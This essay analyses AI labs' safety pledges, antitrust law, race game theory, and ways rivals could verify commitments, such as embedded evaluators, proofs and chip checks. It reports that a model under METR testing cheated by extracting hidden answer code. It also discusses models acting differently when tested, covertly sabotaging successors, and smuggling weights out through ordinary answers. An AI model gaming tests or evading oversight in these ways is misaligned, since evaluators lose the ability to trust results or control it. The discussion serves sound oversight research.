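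On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed a lawsuit of this kind against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). They allege harm to paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

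As Stan described the plaintiffs' case, it rests almost entirely on public statements. Amodei wrote in an essay that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as an acceptance. They rely on no leaked documents and do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

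Good strategy therefore conflicts with legal caution. A leader wants its promise to be public and, at low levels of risk, to depend on what its rival does. Both features make the promise look more like an offer to a competitor. The safest promise under antitrust law is unconditional and made alone, but in the race game a rival would exploit that promise at a risk of 0.3.

The prospect of a lawsuit can also stop cooperation that would otherwise succeed. At a risk of 0.3, both developers would prefer to race if being careful together exposed each of them to an expected legal loss of more than 11.4 points. In the unequal game, a loss of 10.4 points would be enough to make the follower choose Unsafe.

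AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By "moat-digging", the administration means that an exemption would protect the leading companies from competition. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more safety rules and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the Accord's deadlines with the companies.

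Other critics object to leaving the leading companies in charge. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be responsible for ensuring that AI is safe (The Canadian Press, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, 2026). The objection applies to a waiver because the companies receiving it would set limits that also affect smaller competitors and the public. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes another structure for safety talks.

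Companies may not need a new antitrust exemption for much of what they want to do. Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. Altman also said OpenAI could address safety without waiting for an exemption, according to ABC News. An agreement to slow down or coordinate the release of new capabilities is a harder case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing principles could identify genuine safety cooperation of this kind or whether it needed special protection.

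Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement. A favourable answer would reassure them about the government but would not prevent private lawsuits like the one in California. A waiver could provide broader protection, but it would only permit companies to make promises to each other. They would still need a court, a deposit or some other way to enforce those promises.

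### Pledges with punishment

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when companies can choose whether to make a binding pledge. Its model is older than the race game but similar to it. Safe and Unsafe companies move at the same speeds as in that game, companies again share 4 points per round, and a company again loses 1 point per round by being Safe. The prize is 10,000 points, and a race between Safe companies lasts 100 rounds on average.

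Before each race, two companies say whether they will pledge to be Safe. The pledge takes effect only if both agree. A company that refuses can be Unsafe without punishment, while one that signs and then cheats may face a sanction. The researchers compared five strategies.

| Strategy | Willing to sign? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | Yes | Safe if both sign, otherwise Unsafe |
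| Punisher | Yes | The same, but also punishes a partner that signs and cheats |
| Cheat | Yes | Always Unsafe |
| Open racer | No | Always Unsafe |
| Unconditional cooperator | No | Always Safe |

In the model, 100 companies tend to copy whichever strategies earn more and occasionally try another at random. Without pledges, the outcome depends on the risk of a setback. If that risk is above about 78%, most companies become Safe. Between about 33% and 78%, they would do better if all were Safe, but most become Unsafe. Below 33%, Unsafe work is better for the companies collectively in the model, because they reach the prize sooner.

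Punishing all Unsafe work helps in the middle range, but below 33% it also discourages work that is beneficial in the model. Pledges avoid this problem because companies that want to race can refuse to sign. Han and colleagues found that pledges backed by sanctions led to socially beneficial outcomes across the short races they studied. In the middle range, these pledges also produced more Safe behaviour than punishment alone. As in the race game, "beneficial" leaves out harm to people outside the industry.

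The result depends on somebody being able to punish cheats. In the model, a sanction slows the cheat from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5. If another company imposes the sanction, that company slows down too. In one version, it drops from 1 step per round to 0.7 and still moves faster than the cheat. In a harsher version, it stops completely while the cheat keeps moving. Conditional cooperators benefit when punishers drive out cheats, but they don't slow down to punish cheats themselves.

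Real developers have few lawful ways to slow a competitor down. In the model, an outside institution such as the European Union can instead punish cheats without taking part in the race. Whether a rival or an institution does the punishing, the model assumes that the enforcer knows who was Unsafe in the previous round. The White House Accord resembles the model's voluntary pledge but has no formal sanction. California's law does have one, but it lets each company write and revise its own pledge. The model also describes strategies spreading among many companies over many races, so it is weak evidence about how a handful of developers would behave in a single race.

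### The cost of binding too early

A promise that a developer can't change may become a bad one. Anthropic's record of its policy revisions includes several examples. Its 2023 policy required stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In 2024, Anthropic decided that the capabilities it had specified did not call for those safeguards, and changed the policy so that those capabilities would trigger further evaluation instead. It also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing.

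Anthropic later stopped specifying exact lists of controls for future models, which it had found too rigid. A law that froze the 2023 policy would have preserved these mistakes. But each of these changes also gave the company more freedom, and a sceptical rival would notice that. Han and colleagues describe a wider dilemma in which people cannot predict a technology's effects until it is in use, by which time it may be hard to control.

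The race game gives an idea of how much uncertainty a leader should accept. Suppose the leader in the unequal game can bind itself irrevocably to Safe but may misestimate the follower's risk. If its estimate is right, the follower chooses Safe and the leader gets 59. If the follower's risk is really below 0.515, the follower chooses Unsafe and the leader gets 5.4. The leader could get 40.8 without committing, so it should bind itself only if it thinks the chance of this mistake is below about 34%.

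A developer can keep some flexibility by binding some parts of its policy more tightly than others. It could let staff update tests freely, allow stricter safeguards to take effect at once, and delay any weakening until rivals have had time to react. Anthropic does something similar for its protections against the most accessible chemical and biological weapons. It says the details may change but the measures will remain at least as robust. For now, though, Anthropic judges whether new measures are equally robust, and its board can remove the promise through the same procedure as any other change.

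## What can a rival developer verify before deployment?

In the unequal race game, the leader keeps its promise only if the follower would catch a breach at least 43% of the time, without false alarms and early enough to respond. Whether a real competitor could do that depends on what the promise covers.

### What outsiders can see

| What the promise covers | What a rival can see by itself | When |
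|---|---|---|
| The published policy | The full text and every announced change | When the developer publishes it |
| A released model | How the model answers any request the rival tries | After deployment |
| Tests on an unreleased model | Whatever results the developer publishes | Usually at release |
| Training and internal use | Almost nothing, apart from incidents that become public | Often months later, if ever |
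| Security of the weights | Almost nothing, unless a theft becomes public | After the theft |

(The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model.)

If a developer promises to withhold a model and then releases it, the release proves to rivals that it broke the promise. But rivals learn of the breach only at deployment, and in the race game a rival that has slowed down will have lost by then.

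Once a model is public, rivals can send it requests that its filters should block. If the developer promised adequate safeguards rather than perfect ones, one dangerous answer may not mean it broke that promise.

Security is also hard to check because a detailed account of a company's defences would help thieves as well as reassure competitors. Even a developer with excellent security therefore has reason to keep the details secret.

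### Outside tests before release

A developer can let an outsider test a model before releasing it. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published the results of such a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of the model and its unedited reasoning.

METR tried to estimate how long a software task could be, in hours of skilled human work, before the model failed half the time. But the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

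| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. If a safety commitment had set a limit of, say, 50 hours, two honest testers with the same data could have disagreed about whether the model exceeded it.

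The terms of the test also limited what a rival could learn from it. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post. METR said it understood the review to be about confidentiality and had not changed any conclusions because of it. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. Under terms like these, a rival that hears of no problem can't tell whether the tester found none or was unable to report one. The company's veto therefore lowers the detection rate without creating false alarms.

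Testing the finished model also comes late. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do damage inside the company developing it long before release, for example by tampering with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which testing the model alone does not cover. And models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

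METR has tried to address this by assessing companies instead of single releases. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models and described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each participant, and the participants approved what non-public information it could disclose. The public version came out in May, which may be soon enough to inform a rival's plans for the following year, but in the race game even a one-round delay removes most of the deterrent.

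### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called embedding evaluators the key step toward verifiable commitments to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a company was following its safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models.

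Anthropic began giving METR this kind of access in October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. It can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to see that material and tell the public what they conclude from it.

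OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR is examining the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results on tasks. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is helping OpenAI monitor and debug training. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so they will be less useful to a rival.

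The published terms differ a good deal.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Results of METR's risk assessments | Non-public information, but METR can disclose that Anthropic removed something important |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports | Confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
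| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected alignment tests | One report, on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the lab's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they are not allowed to publish results about it. A rival will therefore learn nothing directly about a model before deployment from Transluce's public report. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

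Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement did not meet Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

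One rule in Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI can affect both false alarms and missed breaches. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This should prevent false alarms caused by misunderstood conversations. It also lets OpenAI block a true report of a breach that Apollo can't establish independently by declining to confirm it, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined. Apollo calls its right to explain such limits essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

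A company could also stop giving access. The Transluce and Apollo pilots end after a fixed time, and while they run, OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Anthropic described its commitment as ongoing, but it is voluntary. If Anthropic ended METR's access, rivals would probably hear about it quickly, though they might not learn why. They could treat this as a warning, as investors do when an auditor resigns.

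Nobody has measured what share of breaches an embedded evaluator would catch. A developer could measure this by planting breaches in its own records and counting how many the evaluators find. METR has already worked with OpenAI on a similar stress test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The first large result of this kind of access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent more than eleven weeks at the company with a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and data on computing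 and headcount. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On a benchmark index, one of the important measures, Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. That estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

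These numbers matter to rivals because Anthropic's main promises about competitors depend partly on whether automating AI research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times the original, just short of doubling. With a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, even an inspector with extensive access couldn't tell a rival for certain whether the promises had come into force.

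*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was not false, but a rival relying on it would not have known how close the estimate was to 2.

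In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers learned of this assessment 113 days after that date.

They also had to take much of it on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help competitors move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the omissions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, so readers could not judge for themselves METR's finding that there were no obvious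 ones.

Liam Byrne, chair of the British parliamentary committee on business and technology, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a company can withhold material from publication and still show it to Parliament in confidence, and gave Anthropic a week to do so. A competitor could hardly make the same request, since the redactions are meant to keep the evidence from competitors.

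### Should a rival believe the evaluator?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges first questions METR's independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

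METR has been fairly modest about its role. It warned readers not to treat its June test as "robust formal oversight or accountability", but argued that it was useful to try out methods of outside evaluation before anyone built a formal system. To its credit, in November it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold and told readers how much of the evidence Anthropic had removed, which an evaluator eager to please its host would have avoided.

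The three complaints matter differently to a rival and to the public. The public may want an evaluator that can stop a dangerous release, which METR cannot do. A rival deciding whether to match a leader's caution needs only an accurate report, so METR's lack of authority matters less to it. The rival would care more about independence, because an evaluator reluctant to embarrass its host would miss breaches, as would an understaffed one. Neither problem would cause many false alarms, which do more damage than missed breaches in the race game.

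Funding could create another conflict. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in independent evaluation over five years. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way of paying for them. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, which may force answers to some of these questions.

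Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of verification puts "the cart before the horse", because companies don't yet make structured claims about safety that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned to pass them. An inspector can establish that a company ran the tests it promised, but deciding whether the results mean the model is safe is partly a matter of judgment, and a suspicious rival may judge differently.

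### Why inspection can help a competitor

The redactions in METR's report illustrate a problem known from arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement requires enough transparency to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it endangers the side under inspection. If no level of transparency meets both conditions, the two sides keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in great-power rivalry between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

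In the unequal race game, a leader that is Safe and trusted gets 59 points, compared with 40.8 if nobody commits. Suppose that proving its caution might reveal a research idea that moves the follower half a step ahead. If it did, the follower would take the whole prize and the leader would get 9 points. The leader should therefore refuse inspection if it thinks the chance of such a leak is above about 36%.

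Using an evaluator as a go-between reduces this chance, but the evaluator becomes a possible source of leaks. METR (2026) reported two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. It now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it a more attractive target and gives each company a reason to worry about what METR's evaluators might pass to the other. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for reasons like this.

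Openness can be dangerous even when nothing is stolen. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed this with a model in *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. The team whose capability minus safety is highest wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by choosing less safety.

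The following percentages are a new calculation from the model for two teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 2. Each team considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster.

| What the teams know | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

For a team that knows nothing about either side's capability, a small cut in safety gains too little to be worthwhile. If both capabilities are public, the weaker team knows exactly how much safety it would have to give up to catch up, and it will cut safety to zero if necessary. To stay ahead, the stronger team can therefore set its safety level no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely safe.

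Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that when capabilities are revealed, rivals take more risks if they discover they are close together and fewer if they discover they are far apart. Openness may therefore be safer when one developer has a large lead than when several are close.

In the race game, a follower needs to know how careful the leader is being, and gains nothing useful from learning how capable the leader's models are. The public version of METR's November report mostly informed competitors that Anthropic was speeding up, which is the more dangerous kind of information because it might encourage them to hurry. It contained much less about whether Anthropic was keeping particular safety promises. An evaluator that wanted to support a leader's commitment would do better to publish a clear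 verdict on those promises and keep the measurements of speed confidential, although the public may need to know the speed as well.

### Proof without disclosure

Arms inspectors have tried to build devices that measure a nuclear warhead and show only a red or green light, so they can confirm the warhead is genuine without learning its design. Researchers are working on similar tools for AI.

| Method | What it can prove | Who can check it | Stage of development |
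|---|---|---|---|
| Provable inference | A particular model produced a particular answer | Anyone who receives the proof | Open-source prototype |
| Audit in secure hardware | A particular model got a particular score on a test | Anyone who trusts the hardware | Research prototype |
| Re-running parts of training | The declared training run produced the model | An inspector with access to the records | Research proposals and small demonstrations |
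| Monitoring of chips | How a data centre is using its computing power | An inspector with access to the site or its monitoring devices | Mostly unbuilt |

Provable inference, which covers the answers a model gives after training, has advanced furthest recently. On 2 November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a system described in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The developer first publishes a commitment, a sort of cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights. It can then attach a short proof to any answer showing that the committed model produced it, and the recipient can check the proof without seeing the weights. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could become one of the tools for checking whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

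Proof of which model gave an answer would prevent a developer from having evaluators test a cautious model and then deploying a different one. False proofs and false alarms should both be extremely rare, because the method relies on mathematics rather than an inspector's judgment. But the proof doesn't show that the model is safe, or that the developer has switched on its filters and access controls.

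Producing an answer with a proof also takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as producing it without one, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports a speed of 110 tokens, or pieces of words, per second for a model with 400 billion parameters on a single H100 chip. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes a description of FlashProve as "intermediate progress". A developer could save money by proving only a random sample of answers. Proving one in a thousand would add roughly 7% to 10% to its computing bill.

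Secure hardware can link a test to a model with less computing. Some processors have a sealed area that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter, and they can issue a signed certificate identifying the program that ran there. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that runs a model and a safety test together in such an area, and tried it on Meta's Llama 3.1. The developer doesn't see the test questions in advance, the auditor doesn't see the weights, and both get a certified score. The extra computing is small on newer chips. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured an overhead of less than 7% for typical language-model requests on the H100.

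The method's weakness is that the developer usually controls the building where the hardware is. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's secure processors. With those keys, someone with physical access to a server could forge certificates, so for now a suspicious rival would also want cameras, seals or guards around the machines. The method suits a safety commitment well because it could give a result before deployment, but that result would be only as informative as the test.

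To check how a model was trained, an inspector can ask the developer to keep a record of its data, its settings and regular snapshots of the model. The inspector then repeats a few randomly chosen stretches of the run to see whether each recorded snapshot leads to the next. This costs a fraction of the original training, though that may still be a lot of money for a frontier model. Chips differ slightly in how they round numbers, so even an honest developer's snapshots won't match the repeat exactly, and the inspector must allow enough tolerance to avoid false alarms.

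Such a check covers only the runs that the developer declares. Finding a secret one requires looking at the chips. Suppose a developer uses 1% of its chips for an undeclared run, and an inspector examines k chips chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one of those chips is

1 − 0.99^k.

About 57 checks would give the 43% detection rate that the unequal race game requires, and about 119 would give the 70% that two developers with a 0.3 risk need to watch each other. Both numbers are small for a data centre with 100,000 chips. The calculation assumes that the inspector knows about every data centre and can tell what a chip is doing, and that the developer can't move the work when the inspector arrives.

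Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed ways to meet these conditions in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They describe six largely independent layers of verification, including security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower protections. They believe governments could eventually confirm compliance this way, but caution that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

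Chip monitoring can also verify some promises much better than others. It could confirm that a developer had paused a large training run, as OpenAI did in August, but not whether the developer used the pause to improve its safeguards.

The most relevant tests of weight security are on a smaller scale. In 2025, Roy Rinberg and colleagues studied how thieves could smuggle a model out of a data centre by hiding pieces of its weights in ordinary answers. Their method recomputes answers and looks for deviations that normal variation can't explain. On a model with 30 billion parameters, it slowed the theft more than 200-fold, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. At that rate, a million checks would produce about 100 false alarms, so an inspector would have to look for a pattern before accusing anyone. The method also doesn't cover other ways of stealing the weights.

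### A common measure of capability

Companies that agree to a limit need a way to tell whether a model is over it. When Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how intelligent AI systems may become on 30 November, they suggested a yardstick that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually appear in a text, its perplexity is

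exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

Perplexity is 1 for a perfect predictor and 4 for a model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter. Developers can calculate it with little compute at any point in training, so the evidence could be available long before deployment.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. The limit would then miss some of the models it was meant to catch.

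Even if developers report perplexity honestly, their figures can't be compared directly when their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, while another treats the word as a single token with a probability of one quarter. Both give the word the same probability, but the first has a perplexity of 2 and the second a perplexity of 4. Developers would have to measure per character instead, on the same text. A model that had memorised a public text would look more capable than it was, which could cause a false alarm, but rivals couldn't repeat a test that used a private text, such as OpenAI's own code.

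A developer that wanted to stay under a limit could cheat by training its model to predict the test text badly or by submitting a weaker model. A neutral party could make the first method harder by choosing newly written text and keeping it secret until the test.

Every developer would also learn from published scores how close its rivals were. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, this knowledge makes the race more dangerous when the teams are nearly level. Publishing scores without an enforced limit could therefore increase the danger. An enforced limit would reduce it, since a developer already at the limit would have less to gain by rushing.

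A proof system like FlashProve might help with enforcement if researchers could adapt it to scoring text. At the speed Razzaq reports, a single chip would take about two and a half hours to prove a score on a million tokens. Rivals could then be confident that the score belonged to the model the developer had committed to, without learning anything about its weights. They would still have to find out whether the developer had a better model that it hadn't submitted.

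## What has happened when developers committed first?

Developers have made public safety commitments since 2023, long enough to compare their record with the Stackelberg model. In that model, a leader's commitment works if the leader cannot back out, the follower knows this, and the follower does better by matching the leader. The comparison is rough because the few frontier companies hire from the same pool of researchers, follow the same news and mostly answer to the same governments. If two of them become more careful in the same month, one may have followed the other, or both may have reacted to something else.

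### A pledge to pause

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever their capabilities outpaced its safeguards. No company had published a framework of this kind before.

In its post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the original policy would require its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and would lead competitors to introduce similar policies. It had also hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too. Only the hope about competitors' policies resembles Stackelberg leadership, because sharing evidence works by changing what rivals believe about the danger.

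The pledge affected Anthropic's own conduct, although no law or contract enforced it. To meet its requirements on chemical and biological weapons, the company developed filters for users' requests and the model's answers, and activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025.

Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight. The first versions also promised different things.

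| Framework | First published | What the company would do if its safeguards were not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Pause training or delay deployment |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Not deploy a model whose remaining risk was above "medium", and not develop one further if its remaining risk was "critical" |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Possibly put deployment or development on hold |

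As written, OpenAI's rules were about as firm as Anthropic's. Google DeepMind called its framework exploratory and promised much less. By early 2026, GovAI had counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks.

Other developers had reasons to publish besides Anthropic's example. Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to set out their safety policies. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month, and Elon Musk's xAI published a draft. This timing suggests that the joint promise did more to prompt the later frameworks than Anthropic's example did.

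Anthropic may still have had a good deal of influence, because governments needed a design to ask for and its policy supplied one. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. If so, Anthropic influenced its rivals partly through governments, which the two-player game leaves out.

### The pledge withdrawn

Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism. He added that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

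Anthropic makes the same argument about collective action in its policy, but concedes that a situation in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue "has not yet arisen". It therefore based its decision to withdraw the pledge on what it expected its rivals to do. In the race game, a leader with a revocable promise should do the same. At a risk of 0.3, a leader that expects an Unsafe rival gets 5.4 if it keeps an unconditional promise and 47.6 if it abandons the promise in time.

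Besides competition, Anthropic's explanation was that its danger thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Rivals had little chance of checking whether Anthropic had kept its promise if Anthropic itself could not tell when a model had crossed a threshold.

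Some of the planned safeguards were also beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that protection against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. GovAI also notes that crossing a threshold under the old policy could trigger a costly pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed one.

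Critics accused the company of breaking its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that people had relied on the promise and that withdrawing it would make later cooperation harder, between laboratories and with governments. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Ulysses. When one critic complained that the policy did not specify when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read it.

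By 2026, an Anthropic board member was using the same image to explain the change, writing that the new policy offered more flexible responses than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor.

The main defence is that the policy always allowed Anthropic to revise it, which Habryka accepts. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues that companies know too little to choose binding commitments wisely. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, described the revision as an attempt to find out which firm commitments have the most leverage in a political environment that had turned out worse than the company expected. Habryka answered that a company can't find this out by making commitments and then changing them, because commitments it changes aren't firm.

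The pledge was never binding in the sense the Stackelberg model requires, and a rival could have seen this by reading the document. But employees described it as if it were binding, and recruits and supporters were the most likely to believe them. There is no sign that a competitor slowed down because it trusted the pledge.

Withdrawing the promise openly was also much better than breaking it secretly. Anthropic announced the change before any pause was due, so a competitor that had slowed down would have had time to speed up again. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for the advance notice but insisted that it should still face consequences for having made the promise.

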